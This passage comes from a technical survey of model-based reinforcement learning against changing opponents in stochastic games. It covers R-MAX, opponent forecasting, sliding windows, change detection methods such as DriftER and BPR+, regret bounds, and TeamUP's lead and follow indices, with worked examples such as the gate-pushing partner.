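Brafman and Tennenholtz's R-MAX avoids the mixture because it counts by joint action. It counts the 30 pushes with a pushing partner separately from the 10 with a resting partner, with expected frequencies of 0.9 and 0.2.

Brafman and Tennenholtz call each combination of a state and a joint action an entry. Their learner needs to know the highest possible reward, $R_{\max}$, and a planning horizon $H$. The horizon is the number of steps after which a good policy's average reward comes close to its long-run level. The method then runs as follows:

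1. The learner builds a model that contains the real states and one imaginary state. It labels every entry "unknown". In the model, each unknown entry pays $R_{\max}$ and leads to the imaginary state, which pays $R_{\max}$ for ever.
2. It computes the policy that guarantees the highest average reward over $H$ steps in this model, whatever the opponent does.
3. It follows that policy for $H$ steps, or until it has learned a new entry.
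4. After every step, it records the opponent's action, the reward and the next state. Once an entry has $K$ records, the learner labels it "known", replaces the imaginary transition with the observed frequencies and plans again.

The learner starts with an optimistic model, so it can just try to maximize its reward in that model and never has to decide whether to explore.

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that an opponent cannot exploit this by steering the game away from the unknown entries so that the learner chases rewards it never reaches. During any $H$ steps, either the learner's expected average reward is within $\alpha$ of the best it could guarantee, or it plays an unknown entry with probability at least $\alpha/R_{\max}$. If the opponent keeps the game among known entries, the learner's model of them is accurate, so it can expect about the reward it planned for. If the opponent lets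 it reach unknown entries, the learner gains information, and the number of entries to learn is limited. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, a learner that falls short by more than 0.1 has at least a one-in-ten chance of playing an unknown entry during those $H$ steps.

The theorem covers two-player games with opposed interests. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner achieves an expected average reward within $2\varepsilon$ of the best that any policy with horizon $H$ can guarantee. The number of steps it needs is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, $H$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. The learner might never fill in some entries because the opponent never plays the actions involved, but it still earns at least the guaranteed amount, and sometimes more if the opponent plays badly.

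Polynomial growth can still produce enormous numbers. For a game with $|S|$ states and $k$ actions per player, the theorem sets the number of records per entry at

$$K=\max\left(\left\lceil\frac{4|S|HR_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil^3,\ \left\lceil -6\ln^3\frac{\delta}{6|S|k^2}\right\rceil\right)+1$$

A tiny game might have two states, two actions per player, a horizon of ten steps and rewards between 0 and 1. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the first term is $800^3$, or 512 million, and the second is about 1,900. The table has eight entries, so filling it would take about 4.1 billion visits, or 130 years at one visit per second.

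Part of the reason is that small errors in the probabilities accumulate over the steps of the plan, so the proof needs each probability to within 0.0025 to keep the average reward accurate. Even so, by Hoeffding's inequality, about 550,000 visits per entry are enough for that accuracy, with the same failure probability that the proof allows for each entry. Most of the 512 million comes from a loose step in the proof, in which the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of visits instead of the square root. A programmer can choose a much lower threshold, but then loses the theorem's guarantee. Brafman and Tennenholtz expected practical problems to have many states and long horizons, and they thought polynomial time was unlikely to be "a useful practical guarantee" for such problems.

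Later methods don't use the threshold. Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar (2021), in *Learning Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Posterior Sampling*, also count by joint action, but their learner keeps a Bayesian belief over all possible transition functions and uses every record the next time it plans. For each episode, it draws a transition function at random from this belief, then computes and follows the most cautious policy for that function. A new episode begins when the count for some entry has more than doubled, or when the current episode has lasted one step longer than the last. Early episodes are short, so the learner changes plans often while it is most uncertain. The guarantee holds against an opponent who remembers the whole game and can change policy at every step, provided the opponent cannot trap the learner in a bad state.

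Both methods plan for a worst-case opponent, so in the Lemonade Stand game R-MAX would settle from the start for the safe value of 6 points a day.

### A table by the learner's own action

Munoz de Cote and colleagues contrast R-MAX's transition table, which is stationary, with TeamUP's, which shifts when opponents change but already averages in their responses. For example, an agent at the gate that estimates a 0.76 chance that pushing will succeed can decide whether to push without separately estimating how often its partner helps.

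The own-action table also fills up faster. In a game with three players and twelve actions each, it has 12 rows per state, while the joint table has 1,728. If every row needs 185 visits, each state needs 2,220 visits for the own-action table and 319,680 for the joint table. The gap may be smaller in practice, because most joint rows are irrelevant if opponents stick to a few actions.

Independent learning, which *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) also calls "radically uncoupled", scales well partly because the players do not have to communicate or synchronise.

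But some techniques for own-action tables are safe only if the transitions never shift. Qin and Etesami's players each keep a set of plausible transition tables. After each episode, a player discards the tables that don't fit its latest counts and never adds any back. This works in their games because each player's state moves independently of what the others do. It would fail at the gate. After 200 pushes with a helpful partner, the agent might keep only probabilities between 0.8 and 1. If the partner then stopped helping, the true probability would be 0.2, which the agent would have permanently ruled out.

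### Learning the rules and the opponents separately

A learner that can see its opponents' actions may keep a joint table and, beside it, a separate forecast $\hat\pi_{-i}$ of what the opponents will do in each state. It then combines the two:

$$\hat T_i(s,a_i,s')=\sum_{a_{-i}}\hat\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,\hat T(s,(a_i,a_{-i}),s')$$

This is the formula for the induced transition function, with estimates in place of the true values. *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (2021) uses a similar learning setup, in which the learner sees the full history of states and actions and treats all other agents as a single joint opponent.

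Counting is also the simplest way to forecast the other agents' actions. In fictitious play, described in *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (2013), each agent tallies the others' past actions, assumes they will keep playing them with the same frequencies, and chooses its best response. Fictitious play converges to an equilibrium in two-player games with opposed interests, though not in every game. *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games* (2020) extends it to games with many states by keeping a separate belief about the opponent's strategy in each state. One version is for players who do not know the transition probabilities, but they must still observe the opponent's action at every step.

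Splitting the estimate in two does not by itself cure the mixture bias. In the 40 pushes at the gate, the partner helped 30 times, so a simple tally forecasts help with probability 0.75. The combined estimate is

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.2=0.725$$

which is exactly what the own-action table gave. The advantage is that the learner can now correct the forecast without throwing away what it knows about the gate. If it bases the forecast on the partner's last ten actions, all of them rests, it predicts no help and a success rate of 0.2.

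An own-action learner could also use only its last ten pushes, and its estimate would also average 0.2. But with only ten trials, there is nearly a one in four chance that it would see either no openings or at least four, and so estimate 0 or at least 0.4. A learner with separate tables can use every earlier occasion when it pushed alone, perhaps hundreds of them, and needs the recent data only to learn what its partner is doing.

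The forecast also uses more data. Since the players choose at the same moment, the agent can learn about its partner on every step, whether the agent pushes or rests. If the agent pushes on 40 of 100 steps, the own-action estimate for pushing uses 40 records and the forecast uses all 100.

The approaches differ in what the learner must see and in what it has to relearn when an opponent changes policy:

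| Approach | What the learner must observe | What goes out of date when opponents change |
|---|---|---|
| Own-action table | States and its own actions | Potentially every entry |
| Joint table with worst-case planning, as in R-MAX | States and everyone's actions | No transition estimates |
| Joint table with a separate forecast | States and everyone's actions | The forecast |

All three also need the learner's rewards, unless it knows them from the rules.

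With several opponents, the learner must choose whether to tally each opponent's actions separately or tally their joint actions. For two opponents with twelve actions each, separate tallies have 24 entries per state, while a joint tally has 144. Forecasting from separate tallies assumes that the opponents choose independently. If two opponents each pick left or right equally often but always pick the same side, separate tallies give every combination a probability of 1/4, even though the two matching combinations each occur half the time and the others never occur. Similarly, if two opponents in the Lemonade Stand game move around the island but stay opposite each other, a third player using separate tallies would not detect the coordination.

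## Keeping the estimate current when opponents change

An agent that averages over its whole history may need hundreds of pushes to notice that its partner at the gate has stopped helping and its chance of success has dropped from 0.9 to 0.2. It can notice sooner by giving old records less weight or discarding them.

### Sliding windows, discounted counts and restarts

With a sliding window, the agent keeps only the latest outcomes of each action in each state. If the window holds ten, each new outcome replaces the oldest. After the partner stops helping, the expected estimate falls by 0.07 with each push and reaches 0.2 after ten, however long the partner had helped before. An estimate from so few outcomes is noisy, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2\times0.8/10}\approx0.13$. A window of 40 halves the standard error but takes 40 pushes to clear of old outcomes.

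A window can also cover the last $W$ steps of the game, as in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*. Every record is then at most $W$ steps old, but an action the agent has not tried in that window has no records. A window of the last ten tries always contains data, though some of it may be hundreds of steps old.

Discounting gradually reduces the weight of old outcomes. Each time the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it multiplies all the counts for that pair by $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, then adds 1 to the count for the state that followed. With $\lambda=0.9$, the estimate is eventually as noisy as one from a 19-outcome window, since the equivalent window length is $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$. Ten pushes after a long-helpful partner stops helping, the expected estimate is 0.44 with discounting and 0.53 with the window. After 19 pushes, it is 0.29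 with discounting and 0.2 with the window. Discounting needs less memory because the agent stores only running totals, not the order of outcomes.

A third method is to restart on a schedule, erasing everything after a set number of steps. This is the easiest to program, but the agent must relearn the whole game each time, even if nothing has changed. If an opponent switches strategy soon after a restart, the estimate mixes old and new behaviour until the next restart.

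### How much history to keep

The best window length depends on how fast the opponents change. Suppose the probability of success, $p$, moves by $d$ per visit, always in the same direction. The records in a window of $n$ visits are about $n/2$ visits old on average, so the estimate lags by about $dn/2$. Chance adds a variance of $v/n$, where $v=p(1-p)$. The mean squared error is therefore about

$$\left(\frac{dn}{2}\right)^2+\frac{v}{n}$$

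which is smallest when $n=(2v/d^2)^{1/3}$. Take the partner who tires, whose chance of pushing falls by 0.01 a round. If the agent pushes every round, its chance of success falls by 0.007 each time. With $v$ at its maximum of 0.25, the best window is about 22 visits.

| Window (visits) | Lag | Standard error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
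| 22 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

At the best window length, the error is proportional to the cube root of $d$. If the partner tires eight times as fast, the agent should use a window a quarter as long, and its error will double.

An agent can also extrapolate a steady trend. In *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Ding and colleagues (2023) forecast the next model from recent observations and train a policy for that forecast. This can correct the lag, but their method requires the agent to observe, at least roughly, what drives the change. They also point out that the world keeps changing while the agent computes. More training gives a better policy for the forecast, but leaves fewer observations to forecast from.

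### Detecting a change

If opponents switch suddenly and then stay put, the agent can keep all its records until it has evidence of a switch. MDP-CL, an early method described in *An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2016), compares models at fixed intervals. The agent plays randomly for $w$ rounds, builds a transition table and plays the best response to it. Every $w$ rounds after that, it builds a second table from recent play. If the two tables differ by more than a threshold, it discards both and returns to random play. A switch can go unnoticed until the next comparison, and the user has to tune both the interval and the threshold.

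*Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) describes DriftER. At every step, DriftER uses its model to predict the next state, records whether the prediction was right, and computes a 95% confidence interval for the model's error rate. If the upper end of the interval rises $n$ times in a row, DriftER learns a new model.

DriftER uses the Wilson interval, whose upper end rises after every wrong prediction and falls after every correct one. DriftER therefore relearns after $n$ wrong predictions in a row. If an unchanged opponent causes an error with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, the chance that $n$ particular predictions in a row are all wrong is at most $\varepsilon^n$. This matches DriftER's theorem, which sets $n$ in proportion to $\log\delta/\log\varepsilon$ for detection with probability $1-\delta$. The theorem also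 assumes that the opponent doesn't switch while DriftER is learning.

At the gate, an agent that expects every push to succeed is wrong one time in ten while its partner helps and eight times in ten afterwards. A longer required run of errors makes false alarms much rarer but delays detection:

| Wrong predictions in a row | Average pushes to detect the switch | Average pushes before a false alarm |
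|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 110 |
| 3 | 5 | 1,110 |
| 5 | 10 | 111,000 |

Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the chance of success falls only to 0.6, it takes 24 pushes on average to see three errors in a row.

An earlier version of DriftER required only that the upper end rise on most of the recent steps. Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues tested it in *Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions*, using a simulated energy market where a rival buyer raised its price limit from 20 to 34 partway through. Over ten runs, DriftER detected the switch after 33 time slots on average and MDP-CL after 85. DriftER also predicted 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 58% for MDP-CL. But its average profit was no higher, at 253 against MDP-CL's 261, a small gap given how much results varied between runs.

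More recent work separates the detector from the learner. *DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds a change detector to any algorithm designed for stationary bandits, where the learner repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards are fixed but unknown. DAL doesn't need to know in advance how often or how much the rewards change. In a stochastic game, though, the learner's actions also affect the next state.

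### Switches that leave no trace

No detector can find a switch that doesn't affect what the agent sees. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version that Hernandez-Leal and colleagues use, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other 0. Against Bully, a strategy that always defects, the best response is to defect too. Suppose the opponent then switches to Tit-for-Tat, which copies the other player's last move. The opponent will keep defecting for as long as the agent does, so the agent sees no change and continues to earn 1 a round when it could earn 3 by cooperating.

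The agent can discover such a switch only by occasionally trying actions that its model rates as inferior. R-max# (Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2016) adds this exploration to R-MAX, using a table indexed by state and the learner's own action. Like R-MAX, it is optimistic about each state-action pair until it has $m$ records of that pair. If it then goes $\tau$ rounds without updating the pair, it erases the records, restores the optimistic reward and plans again. In the published procedure, the learner stops updating a pair once it has $m$ records, so it resets each pair $\tau$ rounds later, even if it uses that pair constantly.

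R-max# was tested on a negotiation in which the learner buys an item worth 10 to it. At first the seller insists on a price of 8. Halfway through the test, after 100 negotiations, the seller becomes willing to accept 6 from a buyer who waits, which raises the best possible reward from 2 to about 4.

| Rounds before a pair expires ($\tau$) | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.10 |
| 60 | 1.64 |
| 80 | 2.03 |
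| 100 | 2.16 |
| 120 | 1.94 |
| 140 | 1.75 |
| Never (plain R-MAX) | 1.79 |

R-max# did better than plain R-MAX only when $\tau$ was between 80 and 120, close to the time of the switch, and a learner would not normally know that time. The choice of $\tau$ mattered less when the seller switched among four strategies at random times. R-max# then beat R-MAX at all seven values of $\tau$ from 60 to 140, with an average reward of 1.82 against 1.68. An agent that always knew the seller's strategy earned 2.70.

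Re-exploration can also be wasteful. In some prisoner's dilemma tests, the opponent switched between two mixtures of Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same choice last time. The same response was best against both mixtures. Plain R-MAX earned between 2.86 and 2.91 a round, while R-max# earned at most 2.75.

R-max# is guaranteed to find a near-optimal response to each new opponent strategy if the opponent keeps each strategy long enough. If $C$ steps are enough to learn every state-action pair with high probability, the proof sets $\tau=2C$ and requires the opponent to keep each strategy for at least $4C$ steps.

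### A library of opponent models

An agent that erases its model has to start again if the opponent returns to an old strategy. Bayesian policy reuse avoids this by keeping a library of known situations and a policy for each. Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy designed it for a single agent facing unfamiliar tasks. *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) adapted it to opponents under the name BPR+. BPR+ records the rewards each of its policies tends to earn against each stored strategy. After every round, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the opponent is using each strategy, then chooses a policy based on those probabilities.

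The same idea works with transition probabilities. Suppose the agent at the gate has one model of a helpful partner, with a success rate of 0.9, and another of a resting partner, with a success rate of 0.2. After a long run of successes, the agent gives the resting model a probability of 0.01. A failed push is eight times as likely under the resting model (0.8 against 0.1), so three failures in a row raise that model's probability to 0.84. This is much faster than estimating a new rate, because the agent only has to choose between two known ones. But if the resting model's probability had fallen to zero, no evidence could raise it again, so BPR+ keeps every model's probability above zero.

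When its recent rewards are unlikely under every stored model, BPR+ explores and adds a new model to its library. In one test, the library initially contained models of Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov but not Bully. When the opponent switched to Bully at round 100, BPR+ took until about round 160 to learn a response. When Bully returned at round 300, BPR+ took about three rounds to pick the right policy.

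The agent still has to explore to detect switches that its current play doesn't reveal. When the opponent changed from Bully to Tit-for-Tat halfway through 100 rounds, BPR+ earned 1.67 a round with continued exploration and 0.99 without it. An agent that knew about the switch would have earned 2 a round.

BPR+ uses rewards to detect when an opponent switches policies, which is a problem in games where rewards are rare. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) instead compares the opponent's observed actions with a stored set of policies. Its method keeps a running error for the opponent's presumed policy and treats a high error as a sign of a switch.

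### Regret when the total change is limited

To guarantee good performance, a theorem has to limit how much the environment can change. *Efficient Policy Learning for Non-Stationary MDPs under Adversarial Manipulation* (2019) explains why. Without a limit, an adversary could always place the only reward on the action the learner is least likely to choose. The usual limit is a variation budget, which caps the sum of all changes over $T$ steps. For transitions, the sum is

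$$B_p=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_{s,a}\big\|T_{t+1}(s,a,\cdot)-T_t(s,a,\cdot)\big\|_1$$

A partner who suddenly stops helping at the gate uses 1.4 of this budget, because the probabilities of an open and a closed gate each change by 0.7. The partner who tires uses 1.12 over 80 rounds. A second budget, $B_r$, covers changes in rewards.

The theorems bound dynamic regret, the gap between the learner's reward and the best long-run average reward available at each moment. The window calculation above suggests that this regret grows in proportion to $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ when a total change $B$ is spread evenly over $T$ steps. In that case $d=B/T$, so the error at each step is proportional to $(B/T)^{1/3}$, and summing over $T$ steps gives this rate. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) proves a bound of this form for bandits, using a window proportional to $(T/B)^{2/3}$.

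Averaging old transitions creates an extra difficulty when there are many states. Imagine two rooms joined by two doors, with an opponent who always blocks one door and sometimes changes which. The agent can always leave a room in one step. But an unlucky agent may try each door mostly while it is blocked. In an example of this kind from *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, a window of 400 steps can contain 101 attempts at one exit with one success, and 99 attempts at the other with none. The average then suggests that leaving takes about 100 steps, which was never true. This is why their method adds a margin to its range of plausible probabilities. With the margin, and ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret is at most proportional to

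$$D\,(B_r+B_p+1)^{1/4}\,S^{2/3}A^{1/2}\,T^{3/4}$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. $D$ is the longest expected time the agent needs to travel between any two states by the fastest route.

Scheduled restarts give a better rate in games played as short episodes of $H$ steps. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) proves that its method, RestartQ-UCB, has regret of order $S^{1/3}A^{1/3}\Delta^{1/3}HT^{2/3}$, where $\Delta$ is the combined budget. No method can improve on this by more than a factor of about $H^{1/3}$. For sudden changes, *A Sliding-Window Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrarily Changing Rewards* (2018) gives a bound that depends on the number of changes, $\ell$.

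| Setting | Method | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with gradual or sudden changes | Sliding window | $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| Many states, at most $\ell$ sudden changes | Sliding window | $\ell^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| Many states, gradual or sudden changes | Sliding window with a margin | $(B_r+B_p+1)^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ |
| The same, in short episodes | Scheduled restarts | $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |

When the budget for changes in opponents' play is fixed, a learner must play eight times as long to halve its average regret if its regret grows as $T^{2/3}$, and sixteen times as long if it grows as $T^{3/4}$. If opponents keep changing at a constant rate, the budget grows in proportion to $T$, and these bounds no longer guarantee that average regret will shrink.

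The theory also gives a restart frequency. For a game with four states, two actions, episodes of ten steps, a budget of 10 and a million steps in total, RestartQ-UCB restarts every 20,000 steps, which makes 50 periods. With eight times the budget, it would use 200 periods. However, *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports "a significant gap between theory and practice" in tests of this method. One drawback it identifies is that the learner discards everything it has learned at each restart.

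A learner rarely knows the budget in advance. One version of the sliding-window method splits the game into blocks, tries different window lengths and margins, and favours those that yield the most reward. It achieves the same rate without needing the budget as an input, and RestartQ-UCB has a similar extension. But the theory is of little use in short games. With ten states, twelve actions and 100 rounds, the recommended window is longer than the game unless the budget exceeds about 22, which is enough for eleven complete reversals of the transition probabilities.

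Preparing for change also increases regret when nothing changes. Lecture notes from the University of Washington present a theorem about bandits with two actions. If a learner's regret on a stationary problem is $R$, and $R$ grows more slowly than $T$, then over a long enough game its regret is at least $T/(22R)$ on some problem with at most two changes. A learner keeps $R$ low by rarely trying the worse action, so it is slow to notice if that action becomes the better one.

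### When the change is a reaction

These bounds assume that the learner does not affect how the environment changes. The sliding-window proof requires the probabilities to vary independently of the learner's policy, and Lee and colleagues assume that changes occur whatever the agent does. An opponent who reacts to the learner violates this assumption, and forgetting old data can then remove the evidence of what the opponent is reacting to.

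Suppose the partner at the gate normally pushes, but stops for 20 rounds whenever the agent rests twice in a row. Over 500 rounds this might happen ten times, and a complete record would show two rests before every stoppage. A ten-round window never covers more than one stoppage, and halfway through each stoppage it no longer includes the two rests that caused it. A detector would detect that the partner had stopped, but the agent would then erase its records, including those of the rests. With a library, the agent could recognise the helpful and unhelpful phases quickly but still wouldn't know what triggers them.

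Re-exploration could make matters worse. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues warn that some exploratory actions can cause an opponent to switch strategy. In their experiments, R-max# needed two records of each state-action pair. At the gate, it would therefore rest twice whenever its records of resting expired, setting off another stoppage. The partner would seem to change strategy about every $\tau$ rounds, but the agent's own resting would be causing the stoppages. To discover this, the agent would have to keep its old records and compare what it had done before each stoppage.

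## Choosing states in which opponents' responses are predictable

The agent at the gate could predict the partner who stops for 20 rounds if its state recorded the right part of the past. Suppose the partner stops whenever the agent rests twice in a row, not counting rests during a stoppage. The last 20 joint actions then always determine the partner's next choice, but with two actions each, there are $4^{20}$ such histories, or about 1.1 trillion. A counter with 22 values predicts that choice equally well. Twenty values give the number of rounds left in a stoppage, and the other two show whether the agent has just rested when there is no stoppage. An agent that counted transitions between these 22 states would soon learn that a second rest in a row leads to a stoppage.

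### Recent history as the state

As in the rock-paper-scissors example, let the state $h$ be the last $m$ joint actions, and let $h'$ be the state after the new joint action $(a_i,a_{-i})$. If the opponents follow a fixed rule that looks back $m$ steps, the induced transition function is

$$T_i(h,a_i,h')=\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid h)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the date or on anything the agent did more than $m$ steps ago, so the transitions are stationary and Markov even though the opponents respond to the agent.

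Many well-known strategies fit this description. Tit-for-Tat depends only on the previous step, and Chakraborty and Stone also list a version of fictitious play that counts only recent actions. Liu and colleagues prove that even when players remember everything, cutting their memory to a fixed length causes only a small error, provided their strategies meet a certain condition. The history can also consist of signals instead of actions. In *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (2011), the state holds the last $m$ outcomes, which are signals that both players see and whose probabilities depend on their actions.

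*Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2026) extends the idea to games with their own states. It also discusses a harder case, in which the opponent picks one of several fixed-memory strategies at random before play begins. Finding the best response to such an opponent can require a lot of computation.

The number of histories grows exponentially with their length, which Chakraborty, Agmon and Stone (2013) identify in *Targeted Opponent Modeling of Memory-Bounded Agents* as the limitation of the usual approach. In the Lemonade Stand game, a third day of history would raise the number of states from almost three million to about 5.2 billion.

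### Finding an unknown memory length

A learner usually does not know how far back its opponent looks. If the learner's window is too short, the transitions may shift, and if it is too long, the learner splits its data among histories that the opponent treats alike. *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2010) gives a method that needs only an upper limit, $K_{\max}$, on the opponent's memory.

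For every length $k$ from 0 to $K_{\max}$, the learner tallies what the opponent did after each history of that length. It then finds the largest disagreement between the forecasts based on $k$ steps and those based on $k+1$. Once $k$ reaches the opponent's true memory length, an extra step can change the forecast only by chance. The learner attributes a disagreement to chance if it is smaller than

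$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{v}\ln\frac{4}{\rho}}$$

where $v$ is the number of times it has seen the longer of the two histories and $\rho$ is the probability of error it accepts in each comparison. It chooses the shortest length from which every further comparison passes this test.

The learner needs to check history lengths beyond the next one. Suppose an opponent copies the learner's move from two rounds ago while the learner chooses at random. One step of history predicts the opponent's move no better than none, so a learner that compared only those two would conclude that the opponent has no memory. It would discover the rule if it also compared one step with two.

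Chakraborty and Stone illustrate the method with an opponent that looks back one step and has two actions, $a$ and $b$. Depending on the last joint action, it plays $a$ with probability 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 or 0.7. A forecast without memory uses one probability for all four cases, so it is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. If $\psi$ is the smallest such gap, their theorem requires $(8/\psi^2)\ln(4/\rho)$ visits to every history of the true length. With $\psi=0.25$ and $\rho=0.01$, that is 767 visits to each of four histories, or at least 3,068 rounds. If $K_{\max}$ is 3, the learner then picks the right length with at least 96% probability. With the same gap, visiting each of the 1,728 one-day histories of the Lemonade Stand game often enough would take over 1.3 million days.

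After choosing a length, the learner runs R-MAX with histories of that length as its states. An earlier method, PCM(A), had to visit every possible history of the maximum length enough times. If the true length is 1 and the maximum is 3, the newer method has to learn 4 histories in this example instead of 64.

Choosing a good state and collecting plenty of data do not help against an opponent that punishes exploration forever. In the prisoner's dilemma, the grim-trigger strategy cooperates until the other player defects once, then always defects. It needs only one step of memory, but a learner can discover the rule only by defecting, after which it can never regain cooperation. Chakraborty and Stone exclude such opponents from their theorem.

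Instead of comparing forecasts, a learner can compare rewards. Masoumian and Wright (2024), in *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization*, run a separate learning algorithm for each candidate memory length. Each algorithm comes with a limit on its regret that holds if its memory is long enough. The method repeatedly gives the next turn to the candidate with the smallest regret limit and drops any candidate whose rewards are too low to be consistent with its limit. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its total regret over $T$ rounds is at most proportional to

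$$M\,\big(\mathrm{sp}\cdot B^{m}A^{m+1}\big)^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$$

where $M$ is the number of candidates, $A$ and $B$ are the learner's and opponent's numbers of actions, $m$ is the opponent's true memory length, and $\mathrm{sp}$ measures how much the starting state can affect the learner's total reward. If each player has two actions and $\mathrm{sp}$ stays the same, every extra step of memory multiplies this limit by eight. Masoumian and Wright also prove that no learner can avoid exponential growth in $m$ against every opponent of this kind. To learn faster, a learner has to assume something more about its opponents, such as that they respond in the same way to many different histories.

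### TeamUP's leaders and followers

TeamUP's designers assumed that the important feature of a rival is how closely it resembles one of two ideal types: a perfect leader, which picks a place and never moves, or a perfect follower, which always plays a best response to the previous action of the player it is following. In the Lemonade Stand game, that best response is to stand opposite the player's last place.

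Munoz de Cote and colleagues measure each player's departure from these types with a lead index $l_i$ and a follow index $f_{ij}$, which shows how closely player $i$ follows player $j$. On day $t$, the indices are

$$l_i=-\sum_{k=2}^{t-1} w_k\,\Delta\big(a_i^k,\,a_i^{k-1}\big)^{\rho}\qquad f_{ij}=-\sum_{k=2}^{t-1} w_k\,\Delta\big(a_i^k,\,BR_i(a_j^{k-1})\big)^{\rho}$$

Here $a_i^k$ is player $i$'s place on day $k$, $BR_i(a_j^{k-1})$ is its best response to player $j$'s place the day before, and $\Delta$ is the distance between places. The weights $w_k$ add up to 1, and each is $\lambda$ times the weight of the following day, so a small $\lambda$ puts most of the weight on recent moves. In these formulas, the exponent $\rho$ sets how much more a large departure counts than a small one. An index of 0 means the player fits the type perfectly, and lower values mean a worse fit.

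The planner tolerates departures down to a threshold $B=\delta f_{\min}$, where $f_{\min}$ is the lowest value an index can take and $\delta$ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. With $\delta=0$, only a perfect leader or follower qualifies. Each rival gets one of four labels:

- $L$, if it leads
- $F_0$, if it follows the planner
- $F_j$, if it follows the other rival, $j$
- $O$, if its behaviour fits none of these

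The planner's own label is its last high-level action, which was to stay put, follow one rival or follow the other. That makes at most $3\times4\times4=48$ states. The same three high-level actions are available in each state, so the planner's table has at most 144 state-action pairs, compared with 20,736 for a table based on yesterday's joint action.

The published settings are $\lambda=0.05$, $\rho=0.5$ and $\delta=0.3$. Two places are at most 6 apart, so $f_{\min}=-\sqrt6\approx-2.45$ and the threshold is about −0.73. After the first few days, a player's latest move carries about 95% of the weight.

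Suppose the planner is at 12 o'clock and Bob has stood at 5 for weeks. His lead index is 0, so he counts as a leader. If he then moves to 6, his lead index falls to $-0.95\times\sqrt1=-0.95$, which is below the threshold for a leader. But 6 is directly opposite the planner, so he qualifies as a follower of the planner, with a follow index of −0.05 because only his earlier days at 5 lower it. If he had moved to 4 instead, his follow index would be about −1.39, and he would get the label $O$ unless 4 was opposite the other rival.

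If Bob stays at 6 for another day, his lead index recovers to about −0.05, and he passes both tests. His label then depends on which test takes priority.

With these settings, a rival's labels depend only on the last two days. Any move lowers the lead index by at least 0.95, while all earlier moves together lower it by at most about 0.12, so the leader test only checks whether the player has moved since the day before. The four labels for each rival sort nearly three million two-day histories into 16 groups.

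A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to older moves. In *EA2*, Sykulski, Chapman and two colleagues describe a rival program of the same name, which uses the same kind of indices with $\lambda=0.75$. The table shows the lead index of a player that moves once after staying still for a long time. The player would keep its leader status wherever the index is above TeamUP's threshold of −0.73.

| $\lambda$ | Weight on the latest move | Lead index after moving one place | Lead index after moving six places |
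|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.95 | −2.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.22 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.61 |

At 0.75, a player could jump to the other side of the island and still count as a leader. The planner would take longer to detect a real change of strategy, but it would not misclassify a player because of one stray move.

### What a coarse state hides

TeamUP's labels omit the players' positions and earnings, and a rival may respond to either. Sykulski and colleagues describe one program in the tournament that stayed in one place until its earnings fell below an acceptable level, then moved. Suppose that level is 8 points and nobody has moved lately. This rival is at 10 o'clock, the other rival is at 6 and the planner is at 3, so this rival earns 9 and stays. If the planner had been at 1 instead, this rival would have earned 7 and moved.

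The labels are the same in both cases, so TeamUP counts the outcomes together. Its estimate of the chance that the rival will stay depends on how often the planner has stood at 3 and how often at 1. If the planner changes how often it stands at each position, the transition probabilities it observes will shift, even though the rival's rule is fixed.

In general, let $\bar s$ be a coarse state that groups several detailed states $s$. Counting in the coarse state estimates

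$$\bar T(\bar s,a,\bar s')=\sum_{s\in\bar s}\omega(s,a)\,\Pr(\bar s'\mid s,a)$$

where $\omega(s,a)$ is the share of the learner's visits that took place in $s$. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that such counts also break an assumption behind the usual error bounds, which is that each visit is an independent draw.

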